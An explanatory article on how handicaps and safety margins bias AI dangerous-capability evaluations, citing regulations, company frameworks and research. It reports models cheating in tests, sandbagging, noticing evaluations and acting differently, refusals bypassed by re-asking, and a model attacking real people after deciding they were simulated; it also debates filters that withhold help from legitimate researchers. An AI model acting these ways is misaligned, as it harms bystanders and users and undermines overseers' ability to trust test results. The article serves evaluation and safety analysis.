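An expert attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. For that price, a developer could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result, so the model would probably have had a larger lead if both sides had spent that much. If both had spent $282, the price of one model run, $100 of the expert's budget would have gone to the processor and the rest would have covered only about an hour and a half of work.

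The model's thinking didn't count towards the 40 hours either. Both sides had 120 hours to finish, and the model could produce unlimited tokens in that time, while the experts worked for a median of 67 hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%. The efficiency gain is within the margin of error, but it suggests that a model can use less of a resource the test counts by using more of one it doesn't.

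Some conditions favoured the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the average of the model's runs with the best human attempt, and they paid the experts to read up on the field beforehand. But the experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as many attackers and researchers now would. The number of experiments isn't a fair comparison either way, because at least one of the leading models tended to put several training runs into a single experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

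The efficiency figure also depends on what the two sides know. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 and gave it no scores. Its efficiency relative to the experts, who had worked with scores, fell from 1.12, a slight lead, to 0.54, a large deficit. With so few problems, the fall could be due to chance.

Even processor time combines two resources that aren't interchangeable: the number of processors and how long they run. In this test, being twice as efficient means reaching a given score in half the time on the same processor. It doesn't mean that half as many processors would be enough, because a longer run gives a researcher more rounds to learn from earlier results. For the same reason, ten red teamers working for a week are not equivalent to one working for ten weeks.

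In a safety test, it is most useful to equalise the resource that attackers will run out of first. A novice with free evenings and little money is limited by the cost of tokens, so the red team's spending should match the novice's. An intelligence service can buy all the tokens it wants but may have only a few first-rate hackers, so skilled hours are the better measure. A criminal using a stolen account pays for neither tokens nor skilled hours, and is limited by the number of queries the account can send before the provider closes it.

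## How large should the safety margin be, and who sets it?

Even a red team with the right resources can use only the methods that exist at the time, so it will miss some of what a model can do. Developers can add a safety margin to allow for what the test missed. The margin can be smaller if handicaps have already corrected for part of that gap.

### Correcting for a gap only once

Suppose a developer considers a score of 60% on a hacking test dangerous. Its model scores 40% with ordinary prompts, and experience with earlier models suggests that skilled attackers would get another 15 points out of it. The developer can add those points to the measured score as a margin, or try to bring them out in the test.

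| Approach | Measured score | Margin for under-elicitation | Figure to compare with 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, then a margin | 40% | 15 points | 55% |
| Better tools and fine-tuning, no margin | 55% | None | 55% |
| Better tools and fine-tuning, then the same margin | 55% | 15 points | 70% |

The first two approaches agree. The third counts the same 15 points twice, which makes a model that is probably below the limit look dangerous.

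A handicap is usually the better correction if the developer has the resources for it, because it is based on measurements of this model, whereas using a margin means assuming that the model resembles earlier ones. That assumption is unreliable, since the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 3 points to 28 in Starace's tests. But a margin can cover what no test can, such as a scaffold that nobody has written yet, so most developers need both, with the margin covering only what the handicap missed. If better tools and training raise the model's score from 40% to 50%, 5 of the expected 15 points are still missing, so the margin for under-elicitation should be 5 points.

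The margin has to cover other errors as well. A simple version is

margin = *g* + *d* + √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²),

where *g* is the remaining under-elicitation, *d* is the improvement in methods expected before the next test, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are two independent random errors, such as those from the choice of tasks and from variation between runs. The first two both make the model look weaker than it will be in an attacker's hands, so they add up in full. Random errors partly cancel, so errors of 3 and 4 points combine to 5, not 7. If *g* is 5 and *d* is 4, the margin is 14 points and the model has to score below 46%. The model that scored 50% would fail, although none of the corrections would put it over the limit alone.

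Developers can estimate *g* from their own record. For example, a developer could compare its first score for each of ten earlier models with the best score anyone got from the same model in the next six months. If the gaps were 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20 points, they would average about 7, but a 7-point margin would have been too small for three of the ten models. If the next model is like the earlier ones, the chance that its gap exceeds 20 points is 1 in 11. But newer models gain more from large token budgets, so a margin based on old gaps may be too small.

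### Measuring the distance in tasks

A margin in percentage points is hard to interpret if nobody knows what a model that scores 60% can do that a model that scores 50% can't. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests testing the model on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it. The margin is then the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can manage and the full task.

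Here is an invented series of hacking tasks, of which only the last is dangerous:

| Task | Time a human expert needs | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a known flaw, with hints | 30 minutes | 95% |
| Exploit a known flaw, without hints | 2 hours | 80% |
| Find a planted flaw and take over one machine | 8 hours | 35% |
| Follow a planted route through a small network | 30 hours | 5% |
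| Break into a defended network with no planted route | 120 hours | 0% |

The hardest task the model usually completes takes an expert two hours, and the dangerous task takes 60 times as long. If the length of task models can complete doubles every four months, the model's successors will reach the length of the dangerous task after almost six doublings, or about two years.

That estimate overstates the safety margin if attackers can retry. At a 5% success rate, 20 independent attempts at the 30-hour task have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. A patient attacker can therefore already use the model for 30-hour tasks, which leaves a margin of only two doublings, or eight months.

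The size of the margin also depends on the token budget used in testing, since a larger budget greatly lengthened the best models' time horizons in AISI's hacking tests. A developer that tested with a small budget should allow for a similar increase. If it tested with a large budget, its measured success rates already include the increase.

The last task in the table is also longer than the others and is the only one with defenders. Hours can't measure how far a model is from coping with defenders. The developer would learn more from a series of tasks that adds one difficulty at a time, for example by putting a security team on the 30-hour network before moving to a larger one.

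Clymer and colleagues expect this kind of margin to disappear as models improve, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Developers would then have to argue that their control measures hold, and would have to keep a margin between the model's abilities and those it would need to evade them. OpenAI has already reached that point in cybersecurity, since Astra is rated Critical.

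### What the current rules ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explicitly requires a safety margin. Following the Code is voluntary, but it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

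Under the rules for the most capable models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page sets out, developers must use state-of-the-art techniques to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of sandbagging. At the least, they have to match the elicitation that likely misusers could manage, as well as the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users will have. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must then apply a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and takes into account:

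- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in the model's abilities after the test;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation, or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments;
- safeguards that people manage to get round or switch off.

Under-elicitation is therefore both something to reduce in the test and a reason for a margin. The sensible reading is that the margin covers whatever under-elicitation the test fails to remove. But the Code doesn't explain how much the test should remove and how much the margin should cover, so one developer might count the same gap twice, while another might use its margin to excuse a weak test.

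The Code doesn't set a size for the margin, but it requires each developer to give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk, details the margins, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. An official could use the samples to check whether the model was still making avoidable mistakes that a better scaffold would fix.

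In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI aims to test models at "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", using the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. If it plans to release the weights, it also fine-tunes the model, since attackers could do the same. Where a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI can either overcome the sandbagging, which is a handicap, or use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored, which is a margin. Treating these as alternatives avoids correcting twice for the same problem.

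A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets the EU Code and a similar California law. It promises "appropriate safety margins" but does not specify their size. Its only example is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

On August 7, 2026, for example, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have Critical cyber abilities and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. After more tests, it concluded on September 1 that Astra did meet the threshold. For those 25 days, the company maintained protections that might have turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors, and that many research jobs were still on hold until they met the new security standard.

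This kind of rule encourages good testing, because a developer with a weak test can rule out very little and has to add protections sooner. But it works only if the developer is honest about what its tests rule out. A developer in a hurry to release may decide that a middling score is enough.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* v3.1, from April 2026, creates a safety margin by setting "tracked" capability levels below its "critical" ones. Reaching a tracked level triggers an assessment and proportionate protections before the model reaches a critical one. The margin is the distance between the two levels, and it gives no warning if a new model passes both at once. This is a realistic worry, since AISI reports that two models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since its tests began.

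Anthropic's policy originally relied on fixed levels too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version set the protections required at each capability level, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, provides for risk reports and outside reviewers, and has a section on when the reviewers come in and how much access they get. When a developer argues for each model's safety in a report, the safety margin is part of that argument, and outsiders depend on the report and its reviewers to learn how large the margin was.

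### Who decides

In all these systems, the developer proposes the margin. METR's guidelines have evaluators attest that the margin is large enough, and the EU requires a written justification, but neither gives a figure that an outsider could compare with the developer's margin.

Often there is no clear risk threshold from which to measure a safety margin. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which are too vague to calculate a margin from.

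The study graded companies' documents rather than their practices, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published new ones since. OpenAI's 2026 framework now counts an incident as severe if a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A risk limit also has to set what probability of such an incident is acceptable, and until a developer decides that, it can't tell whether its margin is wide enough.

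California law may discourage developers from committing to a precise margin. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is much easier to show that a company broke its promise if it promised a 10-point margin and applied 5 than if it promised only an "appropriate" margin.

Competition can also shrink the safety margin. Several companies' policies measure risk relative to what rivals have released, which could weaken standards across the industry, according to the study. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, then announce it and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit how far one company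 can weaken its safeguards, but two companies with the same policy could still weaken theirs in small steps, each in response to the other.

A regulator could set a fixed margin, which would be easy to enforce. But 10 points on a quiz about viruses and 10 points on a network attack represent very different amounts of danger, and developers could choose tests on which a 10-point margin is easy to meet. The regulator could instead limit how often a margin turns out to be too small. If the limit were one model in ten, the developer with the ten earlier gaps would need a margin of at least 12 points, and the regulator could check each year whether that had been enough.

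A regulator would need to follow developments at the frontier to notice that new methods had used up a safety margin. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter complained that nobody at the AI Office had that job, and they recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people.

### How quickly a margin runs out

A result is most accurate on the day of the test. Afterwards, people write better scaffolds and find new ways round the safeguards. If the margin includes *d* points for such improvements and they arrive at *r* points a month, it lasts *d*/*r* months. The developer has to begin the next test before then, early enough to finish it and act on the result:

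latest start = *d*/*r* − time to test − time to respond.

If the margin is 6 points and methods improve by 1 point a month, the margin will be gone in six months. Testing takes a month and strengthening the safeguards takes another, so the developer has to start testing within four months. If methods improve by 1.5 points a month, it has to start within two.

The EU Code requires developers to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, which would be too late in both cases. They can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, even though its attackers may have changed. A separate rule partly closes this gap. It requires an update whenever there are good grounds to think the original justification no longer holds, for example because testing methods have greatly improved, but it relies on the developer to notice.

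Open-weight models also limit how long a result stays useful. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs of the network attack The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
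|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months for those from January to September 2025. It has more confidence in the short tasks than in the network attacks, of which it has only a few. It also warns that the estimate applies only to hacking and doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

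The lag for a determined attacker may be shorter. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full capabilities, and it compared models at the same number of tokens instead of the same cost. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help on any task that DeepSeek solves only some of the time. DeepSeek's safeguards would be little obstacle, since AISI got past its occasional refusals by asking again.

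A closed-model developer's safeguards keep a given level of hacking ability from the public for perhaps half a year, after which attackers can get similar help from a model without effective safeguards. A red team that tested those safeguards in January with the best open-weight model may have an outdated attacker by May. Repeating the test every four months, the short end of AISI's range, would keep the red team roughly level with attackers, while waiting six months could leave it a generation behind.

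This also gives defenders a deadline. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months and a company needs nine to replace vulnerable software, the company can't put off starting until the models catch up.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so repeated tests can't replace a margin. The margin has to cover every improvement in methods until the model is obsolete, which could take years.

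### What limited access adds to the margin

Outside evaluators usually see less of a model than its developer does, so their results need a larger margin. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues separated access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combined these into three levels of access. The last column of the table adds what a margin would mainly have to cover at each level.

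| Level | What evaluators get | Suitable for | What the margin still has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, with minimal information | Minor updates and low-risk models | Abilities that show up only through the model's internals or further training |
| AL2 | Some view of the internals, with substantial information | Significant jumps in ability | Abilities that show up only through further training |
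| AL3 | Full view of the internals, fine-tuning and comprehensive information | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results | Future methods, and threats that nobody thought to test |

Fine-tuning is probably the most valuable of these for ruling out sandbagging, judging by the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran.

Smaller restrictions also add uncertainty. If a rate limit allows an evaluator only 20 runs and the model succeeds in half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way, compared with 7 points for 200 runs. The extra 15 points don't include any uncertainty about whether the model was trying. Charnock and colleagues note that access to the probabilities a model assigns to its answers can reduce the margin of error without more runs.

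The EU Code calls for much more than outside evaluators have typically received. It suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas two outside teams had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also calls for enough computing power for long and repeated runs, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score. If a developer can't find a qualified outside evaluator, it may go ahead without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

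The same logic could apply to poor access. A developer that gave outsiders a week and no fine-tuning would have to add, say, 15 points to the outsiders' result, while one that gave them a month and full access would add 5. Developers with models near the limit would then have a reason to give outsiders more access. But this works only if someone else sets the margin, because a developer that controls both can restrict access without enlarging the margin.

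Wider access also creates risks. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, and information about a filter's weaknesses would help attackers if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by letting evaluators study and fine-tune the model through a controlled interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

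## How can a handicap bias the conclusion?

A test can support the conclusion that a model can do something dangerous or that it can't. A handicap that makes one conclusion more convincing usually makes the other less convincing. Evaluators therefore need to know which conclusion they are trying to support before they decide which side to help.

### "It can" and "it can't"

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that outsiders could get past its model's safeguards. It can hire an ordinary red team, slightly more skilled than the outsiders, with or without giving the team a description of the filters. The first two columns of figures are invented, and the last two are calculated from them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

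| Red team | Succeeds if outsiders could | Succeeds if outsiders couldn't | Belief that outsiders could, after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| With a description of the filters | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |

If a team without the description gets past the safeguards, outsiders almost certainly could too, because the team had few advantages over them. If it fails, that is only weak evidence that the safeguards hold. Failure by a team with the description is strong evidence that they hold, but such a team's success may only show that the description was useful.

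Hindering the attacker has the opposite effect. If a model completes an attack on a tiny token budget, it is clearly capable of the attack, but if it fails, it might have needed more tokens.

A developer with enough time can use both teams. It could start with the better-informed team and stop if that team fails. If that team succeeds, the developer could have people who have never seen the description try the same thing, to find out how much the success depended on the description.

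### The direction of the error

The next table sorts common handicaps by their usual effect on the apparent danger. The baseline is outsiders attacking the public version of a model, and the table assumes that nobody has adjusted the result.

| Handicap | Danger looks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the safeguards | Larger | The attacker skips an obstacle |
| Leaving out the security team | Larger | Nobody interrupts the attack |
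| Starting the model inside the network | Larger | The model doesn't have to break in |
| Oracle feedback on answers that attackers can't check | Larger | Wrong answers cost the attacker nothing |
| Counting easily fixed failures as successes | Larger | The model may get credit for an ability it lacks |
| Cutting the model's tools or tokens so that weaker testers can keep up | Smaller | Attackers will use the full model |
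| Repairing safeguards more often than in normal use | Smaller | Holes close sooner than they would for attackers |
| Fine-tuning the model | Either | Training can add skills that few attackers could add, but poor training can damage the model |
| Changing the scaffold | Either | A scaffold that suits one model may hold another back |
| Replacing many novices with a few experts | Either | Each expert finds more, but a crowd may find more in total |

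These directions change with the attacker. Switching off the safeguards, for example, doesn't exaggerate the danger from a thief who has the model's weights.

A test can still underestimate the danger even with a handicap that makes the danger look larger. If the red team with 20 hours against 2,000 gets help that makes each hour worth ten, it has the equivalent of only 200 hours, so the test is still ten times too weak. A criticism of the help is incomplete unless it also accounts for the missing time.

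### When cautious assumptions multiply

Several moderate handicaps can combine into an extreme one, especially if different people choose them. A developer might estimate the yearly damage from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. Suppose a different team supplies each figure and, as a precaution, makes it three times too high. The red team, for example, gets enough help to triple its chance of success. The estimated damage is then 27 times too high.

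| | Best estimate | Cautious figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 3% |
| Damage from a success | $100 million | $300 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $270 million |

The final figure is 27 times the best estimate (3 × 3 × 3). If the developer's limit is $100 million a year, the model fails, although it would have passed if only one or two of the three figures had been cautious.

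The reasonable amount of caution depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose each cautious figure has a 1 in 20 chance of being too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are too low is 1 in 8,000, so the developer has been far more cautious overall than any of its teams intended. If each uncertainty also follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a total with a 1 in 20 chance of being too low is about 6.7 times the best estimate (3 to the power √3), or $67 million, which is within the limit.

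But the errors may well be related. News of a working jailbreak could increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success. If all three quantities tend to be high together, $270 million is closer to the right cautious figure.

Small errors that make a model look safer also multiply. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of a test that falls short in nine respects, such as tools, prompts and reasoning settings. If each shortcoming preserves 90% of a model's performance and they act independently, only 39% remains. The audit also estimates that nine such downgrades would reduce a software benchmark score from 80.8% to 9.9%. This estimate is only a rough illustration, because the audit had measured results for just three of the nine steps, and each of those also involved switching to an older model.

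### How a handicap can reverse a ranking

When evaluators compare two protections, a handicap can mislead them because it rarely affects both equally. An error that affected both equally would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose protection A stops 95% of ordinary attacks and protection B stops 85%, but when the attacker has extra help, A stops 40% and B stops 70%.

| Share of strengthened attacks | A stops | B stops |
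|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 85% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 83.5% |
| 25% | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 40% | 70% |

A is better if fewer than a quarter of attacks are strengthened. A developer that tests only with a strengthened red team will choose B, even if hardly any real attackers have such help. One that tests only ordinary attacks will choose A and may regret it when better attack tools spread. The same reasoning applies to tests of measures meant to contain an untrusted AI.

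The break-even point also depends on how much damage the attacks do. If a strengthened attack that gets through does five times as much damage as an ordinary one, B becomes the better choice once strengthened attacks exceed about 6% of the total.

The developer's choice may also affect the mix of attacks. Strengthening an attack raises its chance of success from 5% to 60% against A, but only from 15% to 30% against B. Attackers therefore have more reason to strengthen their attacks if the developer installs A, so last year's mix is a poor guide to what A will face.

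A handicap can also change the order of two models. Suppose a developer has already released model X and argues that it can release model Y because Y is less capable of hacking. It then repeats the test with a better scaffold:

| Test | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scaffold | 50% | 45% |
| Better scaffold | 55% | 65% |

Both models got the same help, but Y gained 20 points and X only 5. The first row may be accurate for people who use ordinary tools, and the second for people who build their own. The developer's argument fails for the second group. In Starace's tests, a better scaffold helped Claude Opus 4.7 far more than GPT-5.5, which suggests that such reversals could happen in practice.

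Identical conditions are therefore not enough for a fair comparison. To find out which model is more dangerous when skilled people use it, evaluators have to put about the same effort into finding the best set-up for each one. OpenAI didn't do this when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, because it fine-tuned only gpt-oss.

### Research papers that lag behind the models

Many academic papers test old or cheap models, which biases their results in much the same way as hindering a model on purpose. This isn't a handicap, though, because researchers seldom choose a weaker model to correct for anything.

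*Frontier Lag* tried to measure the problem. David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor started with 112,303 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and used an AI model to pick out 18,574 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. For 12,668 of those papers, they could compare the most capable model tested with the best one available at the time of the test. They measured capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale.

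The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date, so the audit assumed that testing for the others took place 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Assuming a one-year delay reduces the overall gap to 3.83 points, while assuming no delay increases it to 14.84. The gap also varied by field, from about 3 points in scientific reasoning to almost 13 in education.

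Readers of a paper's abstract might not notice that the model was out of date. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21% disclosed in the full text whether it was on, and only 2% did so in the abstract.

The lag weakens findings that AI failed at something more than findings that it succeeded. If GPT-4o passed a medical test in 2025, better models can probably pass it too, but if it failed, that is weak evidence about what AI can do in 2026. Someone who searched the literature for things AI can't do would therefore find many claims that were true of the models tested but may no longer hold.

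The audit doesn't show that any paper reached a wrong conclusion, because it didn't repeat any of the tests. It also found no sign that the models were more outdated in papers reporting poor results than in papers reporting good ones. In its main analysis, the difference was 0.29 points in the other direction, well within the margin of error.

### Models that notice the test

Handicaps can make a test look artificial. Real companies usually have someone monitoring their networks, and criminals don't get an instant score for every answer. If a model detects these differences, it may not behave as it would in real use.

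Models have been able to tell tests from real use for some time. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. The newest models often explicitly consider whether they are being tested, a problem the AI Security Institute covers in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work.

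Other figures are lower, partly because they measure different things. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator who searched its answers for the word "test" would have missed nearly all of this awareness. The figures come from different tests, so they don't show how quickly awareness is rising.

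A model that considers whether it is in a test may still behave normally. But if it suspects a test in 96% of runs, evaluators can't easily check this by comparing those runs with the rest, because only about four runs in a hundred would be free of suspicion. Good behavior in all four would prove little, since a model that misbehaves half the time has a 6% chance of behaving well four times in a row.

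In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they studied did worse in the tests, so a developer judging by the tests alone would have thought these models more dangerous than they were. People often worry about the opposite bias, in which a model behaves better when it suspects a test and so looks safer than it is.

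The models' guesses about a test's purpose seemed to affect their performance more than knowing that they were being tested. When Hsu and Arnesen told an agent that it was in an evaluation, its performance didn't change significantly. Telling it the correct purpose shifted its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted it in the other. A model might mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and ignore a warning that it would normally obey.

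A small experiment by peralice (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, had a different result. The experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two of Anthropic's models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the situation as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
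|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The same sentence changed one model's cheating rate by 4 points and the other's by 27. The older model cheated less than twice as often as the newer one without the sentence, and more than seven times as often with it. The ranking stayed the same, but estimates of how much Anthropic had improved would be very different with and without it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and deliberately chose a change that seemed likely to have a large effect.

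The two experiments may be compatible. The added line mentioned agent behaviour as well as a benchmark, so it also hinted at the test's purpose, the kind of information that mattered in OpenAI's study.

Ignoring bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real is dangerous, since a model that can wrongly convince itself that it is in a test can do the same in real use. In an accident during a hacking test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour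 as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Is an overstated risk the safer error?

Those who favour conservative assumptions argue that underestimating a danger is much worse than overestimating it. A developer that overestimates a danger can remove the extra protections after another month of testing. If it underestimates one, people may die, and it can't recall a model whose weights it has published. OpenAI's 25 days of precautions for Astra were an inconvenience that the company could have ended at any time.

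Critics reply that these inconveniences fall on people who have done nothing wrong. According to thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's filters pass certain requests about biology, hacking and the development of leading AI models to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. A vaccine researcher or a hospital's security team may then get worse help than the best model could give. This can cost lives too, although nobody will be able to point to them. (The third category may partly protect Anthropic from competitors, so not all of the cost is a matter of safety.)

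Critics can also accept that missing a danger is worse than adding unnecessary protections and still object to inflating the estimate. Suppose it is 50 times as bad. The developer should then add protections whenever the chance of danger is above 2% (1/50), assuming that they work. If its best estimate is 1%, it can release the model without them. If it triples the estimate to 3% to be safe, it will add them, but it will have counted the greater harm of a missed danger twice, because the 2% threshold already accounts for it.

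The best reply to this is that evaluators may have no honest estimate of 1% to give. They can often defend the claim that a risk is below some figure without having a good basis for estimating the risk itself. Their best guesses also tend to be too low, because tests are more likely to miss an ability than to detect one that isn't there. A figure that looks inflated may therefore be about right.

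Critics also complain that very cautious tests make it hard to tell which protections work. If a red team has so much help that it gets past every filter, a filter that would stop 90% of ordinary attacks and one that would stop 10% both appear worthless. The developer might discard the better one, or spend its safety budget defending against an attacker who doesn't exist. Suspicious testers can also still approve a model they shouldn't. In the auditing game for sandbagging, the testers suspected all three harmless models and still recommended releasing an underperformer.

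Supporters of caution can answer that a protection deserves no credit for stopping novices if the developer is worried about experts. Without lowering the standard for release, they can also test at several strengths to show what each filter stops. This answers most of the complaint but requires more testing.

The case for caution is strongest when a decision is hard to reverse, such as releasing a model's weights. It is much weaker when a developer is choosing between two protections, because exaggerating the attackers' strength can lead it to install the worse one. In either case, the developer can keep its best estimate separate from the margin it adds for caution, so that people who disagree about the margin can still use the estimate.

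### What readers need in order to undo a handicap

A reader given only the figure of $270 million a year can't adjust it. If the developer also publishes the three best estimates, the reader can calculate the $10 million figure or change only the disputed assumption. For example, someone who accepts the best estimates for attempts and damage but thinks the red team's 3% is realistic would get $30 million.

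To make this possible, a report on a handicapped test should state:

- which attacker the test represents, with that attacker's skill, money, time and access;
- every handicap, the mismatch it corrects, and how the evaluators chose its size;
- results with and without each important handicap, at least for a sample of the tasks;
- the best estimate as well as the cautious figure for each assumption, and which assumptions might be wrong together;
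- the number of runs, and how many failures the evaluators repaired or counted as successes;
- how often the model suspected a test, and how much difference this made to its behaviour.

Reports seldom cover the direction and size of the bias well. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, in which an AI judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know which way to adjust the result.

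The basic settings matter too. The 13-item checklist in *Frontier Lag* includes the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold and prompts. Of 3,052 papers whose full text the audit could check, only 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. The share was 3% among papers from 2026.

Some details, such as the filter description given to a red team, would help attackers. A developer can share those details with a regulator or an outside evaluator, and publish only the kind of help the red team received and its measured effect.

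Even with full disclosure, readers can't correct for every handicap by calculation. If evaluators gave a red team both a better scaffold and a description of the filters and tested the two only together, nobody can work out how much each one helped. Readers also can't calculate the effect of anything the test left out, such as the security team missing from Zero Energy.
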